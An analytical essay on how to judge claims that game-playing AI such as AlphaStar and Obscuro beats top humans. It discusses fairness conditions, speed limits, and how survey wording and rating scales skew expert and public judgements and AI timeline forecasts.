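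### A superhuman claim from 20 games

A recent claim about a chess variant shows how these choices combine. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes its program, Obscuro, as the first superhuman AI for the game.

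Obscuro played 20 games against the player who was ranked first in August 2024 on chess.com, the leading website for the game. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move, the most popular time limit for the game. They played ten games a day for two days, so the human had a night to analyse the first ten. Obscuro won 16 and lost four, which corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points. Two equally strong players would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, 1.2% of the time.

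The claim is better supported than one based on AlphaStar's match with MaNa. The opponent was the top-ranked player, the same program played every game, and the player had some opportunity to study it. The score is also slightly stronger evidence than 5–0, even though it includes four losses. At one-sided 95% confidence, it rules out a win rate below about 60% (a lead of 70 Elo points), while 5–0 rules out a win rate below about 55% (a lead of 35 points). But 70 is far below 241, and someone who requires a clear margin could ask for more games.

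The four losses do not by themselves show weakness. A good player of a game with hidden information has to vary their moves unpredictably and sometimes guesses wrong. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect player would occasionally lose to an opponent moving at random. "Never loses" is therefore too strict a test for Fog of War chess and for StarCraft, where players also have to guess what their opponent is doing.

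More importantly, the claim about the best humans rests on games against one person. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 completed games against other people, but they were rated only 1450 to 2006, while the top player was rated 2318. Nobody rated between 2006 and 2318 took part, and a player in that range might have had a style that gave Obscuro more trouble. The game is also much less competitive than StarCraft, with about 19,000 active players on the site's leaderboard in April 2025 and no long-established professional scene to draw talent. Its best player may therefore be further than StarCraft's from what a human could achieve with years of full-time practice.

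One night is also very little time to look for a weakness. Zhang and Sandholm have published all 20 games, so a strong player could now spend months studying them. The match is good evidence that Obscuro was better, in the ordinary sense, than the top-ranked human at fast games. A respondent who takes "better" to mean that no prepared human can beat the AI would need more evidence.

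## What "fair" means in a contest between a human and a machine

Korzekwa's respondents thought the AlphaStar matches favoured the machine, but he asked about fairness in a single question, and people mean different things by "fair". A respondent may be judging whether both sides played under equal conditions, whether both followed the rules, or whether the result shows who makes better decisions.

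The same person can answer these questions differently about the same match. In December 2018, MaNa and AlphaStar played under unequal conditions, since AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit on the map while MaNa had to look around the map on a screen. But AlphaStar broke no rule of StarCraft, because it gave only commands that the game accepts. Its five wins also tell us something about its decisions, though its speed and wider view probably helped. Someone who holds all three opinions could reasonably call the match fair, unfair or somewhere in between.

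MaNa won the live game in January, when conditions were more equal because the agent had to control a camera. But that agent had only about half as much training as the ones that beat him in December, so his win is weak evidence of how well AlphaStar could make decisions when using a camera.

Even "within the rules" is ambiguous, because tournaments have rules that the software doesn't enforce. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes a dispute about OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing the team game Dota 2. Tournaments had disqualified human players for using mice with illegal programmed actions. A Motherboard article compared OpenAI Five to a whole team with programmable mice and telepathy, and called its advantages "basically cheating", although the game had accepted every command the program gave.

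### Seven dimensions of fairness

Canaan and colleagues start from a common view in sport, that a competition is unfair if one side gains a substantial advantage from circumstances that should not affect the game. Chess would be unfair if a player's starting pieces depended on how much weight they could lift, but nobody objects to weightlifting favouring strong people. What counts as unfair therefore depends on the game, and players of the same game often disagree about it.

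They use complaints about past matches between humans and machines to derive seven dimensions on which one side can have an advantage. They do not claim that the list is complete. The last column applies these dimensions to MaNa's match in December.

| Dimension | Question | MaNa against AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides get the same information in the same form? | MaNa saw one screen at a time; AlphaStar got a list covering the whole visible map |
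| Output | Can both act in the same ways, with the same speed and precision? | MaNa used a mouse and keyboard; AlphaStar sent commands directly and could not misclick |
| Experience | Have both played for the same length of time? | MaNa had a professional career behind him; AlphaStar had up to 200 years of play |
| Knowledge | Can both draw on the same information compiled by others? | AlphaStar had learned from a large collection of human games; MaNa had seen none of AlphaStar's |
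| Compute | Do both have the same computing power? | There is no agreed unit for comparing a brain with a computer |
| Psychological | Do fear, joy and fatigue affect both? | They could affect only MaNa |
| Common-sense | Do both have the same knowledge of the wider world? | AlphaStar knew only the game |

Most of the argument about AlphaStar concerned input and output, which are also the two dimensions that organisers of human contests usually regulate, for example with weight classes and bans on performance-altering substances. We usually treat the other five as part of a player's skill when people compete with each other. Canaan and colleagues point out that we may praise a person for calculating further ahead or handling stress better, then call a machine's advantage in the same abilities unfair.

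Matching the two sides on one measure of speed or perception doesn't necessarily make them equal in that respect. OpenAI Five had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, which is in theory comparable to a human's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed that it interrupted spells and coordinated powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. It could see the health of every unit in view at all times, whereas a human would have to click on them one by one. Similarly, a program that plays from screen pixels doesn't see as a person does, because the human eye has a blind spot and poor resolution at the edges.

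Compute is harder still to compare. We could measure the energy each side uses, but we can't easily tell how much of the human's energy goes into the game rather than into staying alive. Counting the positions each side examines heavily favours the computer. Cost matters to somebody thinking of replacing a person with the machine, but it has little to do with who plays better.

### The argument against complete fairness

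Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest between a human and an AI is impossible unless the AI is practically human. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side.
2. Such circumstances can arise on any of the seven dimensions, and each dimension is a matter of degree.
3. Machines differ from people on most of these dimensions, sometimes to the machine's advantage and sometimes to the human's.
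4. Nobody can remove all these differences by helping the human or restricting the machine.
5. Only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a full history of human experiences, would be equal on every dimension.
6. A completely fair contest is therefore possible only against such a system.

They defend the fourth premise by taking each remedy to its extreme. A chess program looks ahead by trying out moves, so we could give the human spare boards to do the same, then the program's tables of openings, and eventually the program itself. Both sides would then be playing the same algorithm's moves. If we instead restrict the machine by banning tables and search, critics can still dismiss whatever remains as mere calculation, so no victory would count as mastery. Nerves are no easier to equalise, because a programmer could add random errors in tense positions, but that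 would defeat the purpose of building the strongest possible player.

These extremes show that neither remedy leads to complete equality, but a moderate version of either could still be useful. A chess player with a spare board, for example, is still recognisably playing chess.

The weakest step in the argument is from inequality to unfairness. The first premise counts only circumstances that should *not* affect the game, while the fifth requires equality on every dimension. Two human professionals also differ in experience, preparation and nerves, and spectators consider their match fair because these differences are part of what it tests. If fairness required equality on all seven dimensions, no two people would ever have played a completely fair game. The differences between humans are small compared with 200 years of practice, but that is an objection to the size of the difference, and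 a smaller one might be acceptable.

An unequal condition may also have no effect. Before IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its developers prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from him. Kasparov argued that he should have been able to see Deep Blue's earlier games. His objection to this unequal knowledge was reasonable, but according to the developers, none of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the match.

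A more useful standard is whether a contest is fair enough for a stated purpose. Canaan and colleagues cite rules that Peter Stone and other researchers drew up for a football match between people and robots. Stone's group wanted to preserve the essence of the game, so that if the robots won, most people would agree they had won at football. The robots may not run much faster than a human and may communicate only through sounds a human could hear, but they don't have to feel nervous as a human player might.

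Different purposes call for different conditions. To find out whether AI makes better decisions than people, we need to limit its speed and its view of the map. An engineer applying similar methods to a practical problem may want both advantages, and Canaan and colleagues agree that they can be very desirable outside games. They also think unequal contests are useful as benchmarks, partly because researchers who succeed in one usually go on to build systems that rely less on the advantages.

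Their argument does succeed against a larger claim, that winning a game can show a machine has human-level intelligence. We expect a person who plays Go at the highest level to be able to play on a board of another size or lose on purpose. Most programs of the time could do neither without further training, and an ordinary match under equal conditions would not have revealed this.

### How fast AlphaStar played

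DeepMind said AlphaStar played at speeds similar to a human's, but many viewers thought it plainly did not. Korzekwa expected to settle the matter easily from the replays, because they list the commands each player gave.

The figures from the second game against MaNa support DeepMind's claim. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa was also faster in short bursts. His highest average over five seconds was 615 APM, or about 51 actions, compared with 495 APM, or about 41 actions, for AlphaStar.

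But the two players were doing different things at their fastest. MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he switched back and forth between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving either a new order. Korzekwa suggests he may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar was fastest near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It kept its army bunched together, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and sent units to attack MaNa's workers once most of his army was gone.

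Many human actions make little difference to the game. Korzekwa tested this on himself in two games against StarCraft's built-in AI. He averaged 50 actions per minute when playing normally and 130 when adding unnecessary commands, and did about equally well in both. Some useful commands are much easier to give than others. Serral, the champion, once gave 100 commands in ten seconds, but about a third came from repeating or holding down a key to produce new units.

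Korzekwa therefore compared the two sides in combat. He took 15 tournament replays of players StarCraft fans had recommended as exceptionally fast and recorded their peak APM over five seconds, in and out of combat. Outside combat, professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat they mostly peaked at 200 to 350, though some peaks were much higher. The highest combat peaks all seemed to include repeated clicks or production orders, so he was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM through fighting alone.

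AlphaStar reached almost 500 APM even in its slowest win against MaNa. Across the match, Korzekwa found 14 occasions on which it averaged more than 400 in combat for five seconds, all with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. Whether that is human speed depends on which human speed we choose:

| Possible limit on five-second peaks | APM | Was AlphaStar's 495 in game two within it? |
|---|---|---|
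| MaNa's own peak in the same game | 615 | Yes |
| Common professional peaks outside combat | 550–600 | Yes |
| The most that Korzekwa was confident of in combat | 400–450 | No |
| Most professional peaks in combat | 200–350 | No |
| Lowest combat peak he found for a winning professional | 215 | No |

DeepMind and its critics could both cite accurate numbers. The combat figures are more relevant, because AlphaStar won its games in battles, but they are less certain. Korzekwa judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when each measurement covers only five seconds. But he looked for fast players, which should have raised the human figures, and the gap between 350 and almost 500 is wide.

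He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. It is harder to show that AlphaStar would have lost without that advantage. Faster programs had never come close to professional level, so speed alone was not enough, but it may still have been necessary. To find out, an investigator would have to play the same agent against the same opponents under several speed limits.

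### The camera and the limits on the ladder

A human has to use actions to look around and to select units to check their condition. AlphaStar in December did not, because it could see the whole map. Even with the same APM limit, it would therefore have had more actions left for fighting. It could also direct units in distant places at the same time, which Korzekwa says it did to great effect against MaNa.

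The agent in the live game had to remember what was happening outside its camera view. It seemed to split its army less readily and to be less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map. This fits the explanation that the camera caused its loss, though an undertrained agent might have had the same trouble.

For the ladder test in the summer of 2019, DeepMind required AlphaStar to use a camera and consulted professional players about further restrictions, particularly on its actions per minute (APM) and per second. The limit per second matters because the previous December, AlphaStar seemed to hold back much of its allowance and use it in decisive battles. In replays from accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar, Korzekwa found no peak above 380 APM, and the highest peak did not occur in combat.

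That is below the highest speed Korzekwa was confident a human could manage in battle, so the new limits probably answered most complaints about raw speed, but they did not address precision. He also had some doubts about how DeepMind had chosen the numbers. He expected professionals to find a good limit if they could watch the agent or play against it while DeepMind adjusted the cap, but he was less confident they could find one just by thinking about it.

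### Experts who disagree about speed

Professional players disagreed about whether to limit the AI at all. In 2017, MIT Technology Review asked two leading South Korean players how they would fare against an AI and what rules would keep the contest fair. Lee Jaedong, recently retired and working as a commentator, agreed with experts who wanted to cap the AI's actions per minute (APM) at a high human level. Byun Hyun Woo, the 2016 world champion, thought any restriction would diminish the point of matching the best human against the best AI.

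Byun was also much more confident of winning. He did not expect an AI to beat a professional in his lifetime, and planned to confuse it with unconventional tactics and stop it from scouting his base. Lee thought an AI might win because it never tires and can move much faster than a person. Their predictions may have shaped their views on the rules, since a cap seems less necessary to someone who expects to win without one. But Byun's position doesn't depend on his confidence, because a cap would interfere with a contest meant to show which side wins when each plays at its best.

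A former semi-professional player who had coached StarCraft and co-written a machine-learning paper on it raised a more basic objection to the speed debate in a reply to Korzekwa's article. He argued that skill in StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly. A beginner needs seconds to find a move that a professional finds in milliseconds. MaNa's rapid key presses show that human hands can move faster than they usually do in a battle, so the limit on players is how fast they can decide. Similarly, a human loses speed chess to a strong program for reasons unrelated to how fast anyone can move the pieces. On this view, capping AlphaStar's speed removes part of the skill the match is supposed to test.

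This is a good objection to treating every fast action as a mechanical trick, but it is less convincing about the limits of human hands. Switching between two groups with the same keys is much easier than clicking accurately on a dozen moving units, and the fast human bursts that Korzekwa examined tended not to need accurate clicks. The player predicted that an AI with a mouse, a keyboard and human-like motor control would make largely the same "inhuman" plays. This prediction can at least be tested, and if he is right, the complaints about output matter less than most critics thought.

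Even then, people could disagree about what the match should measure. Korzekwa wanted to know whether AI can make better decisions, not faster ones, since everyone already knew that computers are fast. Someone who shares his interest can accept that quick thinking is a real StarCraft skill and still want to limit the AI's speed. Another participant in the discussion suggested setting the cap a little below human level. If the AI still won, hardly anyone could attribute the win to speed, although a loss would be hard to interpret.

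### Grok 5 and the terms of a match

Elon Musk set limits on Grok 5's input and output in advance for his League of Legends challenge. The post that TheGamer quotes requires Grok 5 to watch through a camera, see no more than a person with 20/20 vision would, and have "reaction latency and click rate no faster than a human". The post doesn't limit how much Grok 5 may practise or how much computing power it may use.

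It also doesn't specify which human. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) describes the limit as average human capabilities, and International Business Times describes it as no faster than a professional. If the limit is an average human, Grok 5 would be slower than its opponents and could win only by playing better in other ways. If the limit is a professional, a win would not fully settle the old argument, because an AI might match a professional's best reactions throughout a long match.

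Faker, T1's best-known player, wanted a reaction limit for much the same reason as Korzekwa. According to NOWnews, he said the match would lose its meaning if the AI could dodge every attack instantly. He said judgement and positioning should decide it. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, warned on the same television programme that without restrictions the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker.

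The match does not appear to have taken place. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) expected Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the model Musk's company launched in July was Grok 4.5. PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* reports that Musk had challenged "the best human team" without naming one, and that T1 volunteered. Znews' *T1 kết thúc 3 năm thống trị Liên Minh Huyền Thoại* (2026) reports that T1 then lost in the semi-finals of the 2026 world championship on 9 November, so it is no longer the obvious opponent.

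### Tests without a human opponent

Conditions can matter just as much when an AI takes a test alone. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles when it receives only the puzzles, and 95% when extra software keeps a record of what it has already tried. The lower score is better for comparing it with models that had no such software, and the higher score shows what it can do with good support. Comparing it with humans is harder, because the record could be seen as only a replacement for the memory that people bring to the puzzles, or as help that people did not have. Respondents who are told only the higher score can't judge which of these views is right.

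### Telling players that the opponent is superhuman

Judgements of fairness may also depend on what people know about their opponent. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, studied this mainly by having Google's language model Gemini role-play StarCraft players of different skill levels. They told some of these personas that their opponent was superhuman. Each persona then rated the opponent's fairness from 1 to 5.

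When the personas knew about the opponent's superhuman speed, their average fairness rating rose from 1.85 to 3.65 among novices and from 1.55 to 3.45 among experts. However, the published account is inconsistent. According to one passage, disclosure lowered fairness by about 0.7 points. A table lists the low ratings under a human-level opponent, so the comparison may mix the effect of disclosure with the effect of a stronger opponent. The opponent's chat messages also included boasts about its speed when the personas had been told about it, which makes the effect of knowing even harder to isolate.

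Chua and colleagues also ran a study with 32 human participants and found the opposite effect. Players who knew that their opponent was superhuman rated it as less fair than players who faced a superhuman opponent without knowing. The average rating was 2.20 among novices who knew and 3.50 among those who didn't, compared with 2.67 and 4.25 among intermediate players, and 3.00 and 3.75 among experts. The 32 participants were spread over three skill levels and three conditions, which leaves fewer than four per group on average, so one person's rating can move a group's average by half a point or more.

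The human results are therefore only weak evidence that knowing about an AI's abilities makes it seem less fair. They are stronger grounds for distrusting the simulated results, which pointed in the opposite direction at every skill level both studies covered. Researchers who want to know how players judge fairness still have to ask players, and should record what those players knew about the opponent when they answered. Most people who met AlphaStar on the ladder did not know what they were playing, while everyone in Korzekwa's survey did.

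## How wording and answer scales change the result

*Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) describes four steps in answering a survey question. A respondent works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement from it, and picks the closest answer on the form. Respondents who agree about the facts may diverge at any of these steps.

Korzekwa asked, "Overall, how do you think AlphaStar's performance compares to the best humans?" To understand this, a respondent has to decide who the best humans are and which AlphaStar he meant, since eleven different agents had played. His discarded "macro" question failed at this comprehension step. Respondents also differ in what they can recall. One person may have watched every game, while another may have seen a few highlights and then read a long online argument about clicking speed.

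Few respondents had a rating of AlphaStar ready, so most probably formed one on the spot from whatever was on their minds. Korzekwa lists his fairness question before this one. If the form used the same order, respondents had just been thinking about AlphaStar's advantages when they rated its play, and some may have given it a lower rating as a result. They also had to express their opinion as a number from 0 to 10, and two people with the same opinion may choose different numbers.

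The investigator sees only the final number, and a larger sample doesn't show which step went wrong. An experiment can help by giving each random half of the sample a different version of the question. The halves differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording or the scale.

### The numbers on the scale

In July 1988, a German polling institute asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991, *Rating Scales*). They answered on an eleven-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered 0 to 10 for some respondents, chosen at random, and −5 to +5 for the others. On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% chose one of the six lowest steps, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 ladder. With both ladders converted to 0–10, the average was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

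Schwarz and colleagues tested whether people simply dislike giving themselves a negative number by having 101 students rate either their own success or their parents' in a written questionnaire. Using negative numbers on the scale raised the ratings of parents' success from 7.04 to 8.13 and of the students' own from 5.96 to 7.38, and the two increases did not differ reliably. In another experiment, 22 students read somebody else's answers. They guessed that a person had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month when he had marked his satisfaction with his health as −4, and 1.0 times when he had marked the same step as 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

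Schwarz and colleagues conclude that people use a scale's numbers to interpret its words. "Not at all successful" means an absence of success next to a 0 but suggests failure next to a −5. They advise using negative numbers when the scale runs between two opposites, and starting from 0 when it measures the amount of one thing.

Korzekwa's scale mixes the two kinds. Its labels, "much worse" and "much better", are opposites with equality halfway between them, but its numbers, 0 to 10, look like marks out of ten. Because 5 has no label, some respondents may take it to mean level with the best humans, while others may grade AlphaStar's play, giving 5 for mediocre play and 9 for play as good as the champion's. The first reading fits the labels better.

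Korzekwa may therefore have undercounted the respondents who doubted that AlphaStar was as good as the best humans. If a respondent treated the scale as marks out of ten, a 7 meaning "strong, but short of the best" would look like an answer in AlphaStar's favor.

A scale from −5 to +5 would make equality easier to find, but it might also shift the answers in a direction that is hard to predict. The closest comparison is probably a study by O'Muircheartaigh and others that Bottoni and Aizpurua describe. Its respondents compared television adverts with programmes on a scale from "much less" to "much more" entertaining. As in the German survey, negative numbers shifted answers towards the high end.

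Bottoni and Aizpurua found the opposite when they analysed interviews with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When asked about its effect on people across the world, 82% chose a point below the middle if those points had negative numbers, compared with 71% if the scale ran from 0 to 10. Across five questions, negative numbers lowered the average by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used the negative numbers to stress how serious they thought the problem was, but they had no other topic to test this on. Respondents annoyed by DeepMind's claims about AlphaStar might have done something similar.

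Shifts of less than a point matter more when an investigator counts how many people fall on each side of the scale's middle. The difference between 34% and 13% would be about four of Korzekwa's 20 respondents.

Word labels at every step may be a better remedy. In *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales*, Sangster, Willits and colleagues report 24 experiments with seven-point scales, numbered either 1 to 7 or −3 to +3. Students and university staff mostly followed the German pattern. In one group of students, 84% rated their university above the middle of the scale when it had negative numbers, and 75% when it didn't. But in four questions to Montana farmers and ranchers, every step had a word label as well as a number, and the choice of numbers made no significant difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these four questions were about different topics from the ones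 without word labels, but labelling every step takes little effort.

In the Montana survey, crop farmers who had to rate changes in the cattle industry tended to choose the middle of the scale, especially when it was numbered 0. If there is no "don't know" option, a respondent who has never played StarCraft may do the same, and the investigator will take the answer to mean that they think AlphaStar and the best humans are equal.

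### Asking for a year or for a probability

The best evidence on how wording affects forecasts about AI comes from AI Impacts' large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts included questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

AI Impacts asked about the timing of human-level AI in two ways. In what it calls the fixed-probabilities version, a random half of respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years version, in which they gave the chance that it would happen within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each person had the same version throughout the survey, to avoid confusion.

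AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that the two versions gave different results. The median respondent to the first version said the chance would reach 50% in 40 years, but the median respondent to the second gave only a 30% chance of it happening within 40 years. If wording made no difference, the second median would have been 50%, because the half of respondents who think the chance will reach 50% within 40 years must also put the chance within 40 years at 50% or more. The comparison is possible because a typo made the form ask about 40 years instead of 50.

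The 2016 survey also asked when machines would be able to do particular occupations. The medians allow the same comparison for several of them:

| What machines can do | Within | Chance implied by the fixed-probabilities version | Chance given in the fixed-years version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
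| AI researcher's job | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| Every task | 40 years | 50% | 30% |

AI Impacts says that the fixed-years version always produced later forecasts, but at least one pair of medians is tied. In both versions, the median forecast was an even chance that truck drivers would be replaceable within ten years. The other medians were all later in the fixed-years version, and the gap for AI researchers is very large.

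The later surveys had the same result. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that in 2023, respondents who gave years put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

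The combined date also depends on how the investigators weight the two versions. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers to show how the chance rises over time, then averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047. In the paper's 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues explain that they weighted both versions equally because they did not know which was more accurate. If they had used only one, the date would have been about 2040 or about 2057.

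The wording very likely caused the difference, because respondents were randomly assigned to a version, each version had hundreds of respondents, and the pattern appeared in all three surveys. The comparison can't show which version comes closer to what researchers believe or to what will happen, and it doesn't explain why the answers differ. Perhaps people who doubt that something will happen soon can easily write down a low probability, while people who must name a year for a 90% chance have to accept that it will almost certainly happen some day. The years on the form may also suggest to respondents what a normal answer is.

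### Asking about tasks or occupations

An even larger gap appears when investigators ask about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave forecasts for every task and 774 for every occupation. AI Impacts assigned people to one or the other at random. The definitions are almost the same. Machines must do the work better and more cheaply than humans, and respondents should consider whether this is feasible, whatever employers decide to do. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

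| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising and say that they don't know what causes it. The paper and its preprint offer several possible explanations:

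- Respondents may not connect tasks and occupations as closely as the definitions suggest.
- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents in the occupations group first considered four specific jobs, and then named one that they thought would be among the last to go.
- They may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations, but not when they read about tasks.
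- They may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to.

Disruption seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, because that would require many respondents to expect a very severe and lasting interruption of science. The write-in answers are also evidence against physical work as an explanation. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77.

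The earlier questions are a more likely explanation. In 2016, the median respondent who gave years said 50 years for the job of AI researcher alone, while the median in the other group was 40 years for every task, which includes AI research. Thinking about a specific difficult job may remind people of obstacles that they overlook when they consider "every task". But the answers within the occupations group weren't consistent either. The median was 100 years for one of the last jobs to be automated but only 90 years for all jobs, which include that one.

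AI Impacts could separate these explanations by asking some respondents about all occupations without first asking about specific jobs, and asking others the same question with the instruction about disruption. So far the two questions have differed in several ways at once, so random assignment shows only the combined effect of those differences.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests reporting a single forecast for when it would be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations". This avoids an arbitrary choice between the task and occupation questions, but readers also need to know that the answers to them were about 70 years apart.

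Some changes in wording have no visible effect. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for some respondents it added an example about reducing bias to the definition. The two groups gave practically identical answers. Other changes produce inconsistent answers. The median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control the AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

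Grace and colleagues take large wording effects as evidence that even the combined answer to a single question is not an accurate guide. But those answers are forecasts, some of them about events decades away. Someone who has just watched AlphaStar play has more evidence to judge from, so wording may matter less. It could also matter more, since Korzekwa's form doesn't define "better" or "fair", while AI Impacts defined its terms. The German ladder experiment shows that people's ratings of their own lives also depend on the scale, but we can only infer how far any of this applies to judgements about a game.

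### Three questions rewritten

Before sending out a survey, researchers can test the questions in cognitive interviews. A few people answer the draft while thinking aloud, and the interviewer asks what they took each question to mean and how they chose their answers. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it tested its questions this way. The interviews can reveal problems that the answers alone don't show. In a study that Sangster and colleagues describe, people rated their finances on a picture of a thermometer, and some said afterwards that it had made them think of the weather.

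**Overall level.** Korzekwa's wording leaves open the opponent, the conditions and the size of the lead, and his scale leaves open the meaning of 5. A more precise version might be:

> In December 2018, five AlphaStar agents each played one game against MaNa. Both sides played Protoss, and the agents did not have to move a camera. Suppose DeepMind picks one of those agents at random for each of 100 new games, under the same conditions, against the strongest Protoss specialist of 2018. The player has had a week to study the replays. How many of the 100 games would AlphaStar win?
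>
> *A number from 0 to 100 / I don't know StarCraft well enough / I know StarCraft but can't estimate this*

The form should name the player. Serral, the champion, would be an awkward choice because he plays Zerg, and AlphaStar had trained only against Protoss. The answer needs no labelled scale, since 50 means the two sides are equal. The investigator can decide in advance to count anything above 50 as "better" and 90 or more as "clearly better". A second question could repeat the first with a camera and a speed limit.

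Interviewers should ask people how they chose their number. If someone says, "I think it would win 80, but I put 60 because it clicks too fast," the question hasn't separated strength from fairness. Interviewers should also find out whether people notice the week of preparation, and whether those who choose "can't estimate" have no opinion or just dislike giving numbers.

**Fairness.** "How fair were the AlphaStar matches?" covers all eleven games and several meanings of "fair". It is easier to ask about one condition and one series:

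> This question is about MaNa's five games in December 2018. AlphaStar could see every visible unit on the map at once, while MaNa had to move a camera. How did this difference affect the series?
>
> *It helped AlphaStar, which would probably have lost the series without it / It helped AlphaStar, which would probably have won anyway / It made no real difference / It helped MaNa / Don't know*

The threshold here is whether the camera changed the winner of the series, and a second question can ask the same about speed. Neither question covers what a match ought to allow, so the investigator should ask that separately, for example: "If a match is meant to show which side makes better decisions, should the AI have to use a camera?" The answer options could be "yes", "no" and "don't know".

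An interviewer would probably find that "without it" is still ambiguous. Some people will imagine the December agents having to use a camera, which they had never learned to do. Others will imagine agents that had trained with a camera from the start and would presumably cope much better. The final wording should specify which agents it means. The question may also suggest to people that the camera mattered, so interviewers should ask whether people had thought of the camera before they read the description.

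**A forecast.** Korzekwa's question about when people would see an agent "very clearly better than the best humans" left its limits and the required certainty open, and mixed what is possible with what a company chooses to build. One could ask instead:

> Imagine a program that sees only the picture on the screen, takes at least 200 milliseconds to react, and never averages more than 350 actions per minute over any five seconds. It plays 100 games against the reigning StarCraft II world champion on current tournament maps and wins at least 90. The champion has had a month to practise against it. Such a program is "feasible" once a leading lab could build it within a year if it chose to. In how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that it is feasible?
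>
> *A number of years for each / Never / Don't know*

The limit of 350 is at the top of the range in which Korzekwa found most professional peaks in battle. It is stricter than anything professionals face outside battle, so hardly anyone could attribute the program's wins to speed. The definition of "feasible" comes from AI Impacts. Respondents using it don't have to guess a company's plans, but nobody can directly observe that a lab could have built something. An investigator who wants to check the forecasts later may prefer Korzekwa's wording, "see (in public)", though the answers will then partly reflect business decisions.

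In a large survey, a random half of respondents could instead give the chance that the program will be feasible within two, five and ten years. Researchers should test both versions in interviews and find out whether people who answer "never" think the program is impossible or only that no company would bother to build it.

### The price of longer questions

The first rewritten question has about 70 words, compared with 12 in the original. It takes longer to answer, so the investigator can ask fewer questions. AI Impacts deals with this by giving most questions to a random 5% to 50% of its respondents each. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the last page, so long definitions don't necessarily drive people away. But AI Impacts paid its respondents, and unpaid friends may be less patient.

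Korzekwa couldn't have divided his sample in the same way, because two versions would have had only ten respondents each. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 vary about as much as they did in Bottoni and Aizpurua's interviews, a difference of less than roughly 2.3 points between groups of that size could easily be chance. The effect in the German survey was 0.9. With 20 people, it makes more sense to choose one version and spend an afternoon on interviews.

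Each condition added to a question is also one more that a hurried respondent may overlook. AI Impacts explicitly told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, but after its own tests it still suspected that some had thought about adoption. A precise question is also narrower. Someone may think that AlphaStar would win 70 of the 100 games in the first rewrite and still not consider it better than the best humans, because it had learned only one race and one map. The investigator can keep a short general question as well, but should report its results separately.

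Finally, new wording makes it harder to compare surveys. When Zhang and others repeated the 2016 survey of AI researchers in 2019, they changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that much of the 2019 data is therefore not directly comparable with its own. AI Impacts has kept almost all of its questions the same, including the pairs that get inconsistent answers, because a change in the answers to an imperfect question can still show that opinion has changed.

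## Who decides that a milestone has been met

Researchers can score a forecast only after someone decides whether the event happened, a decision forecasters call "resolution". Resolution matters for AI Impacts' 2016 survey because researchers hoped to use its short-term forecasts to judge the long-term ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, notes that respondents expected many milestones within ten years, so the results would show how reliable individual experts were.

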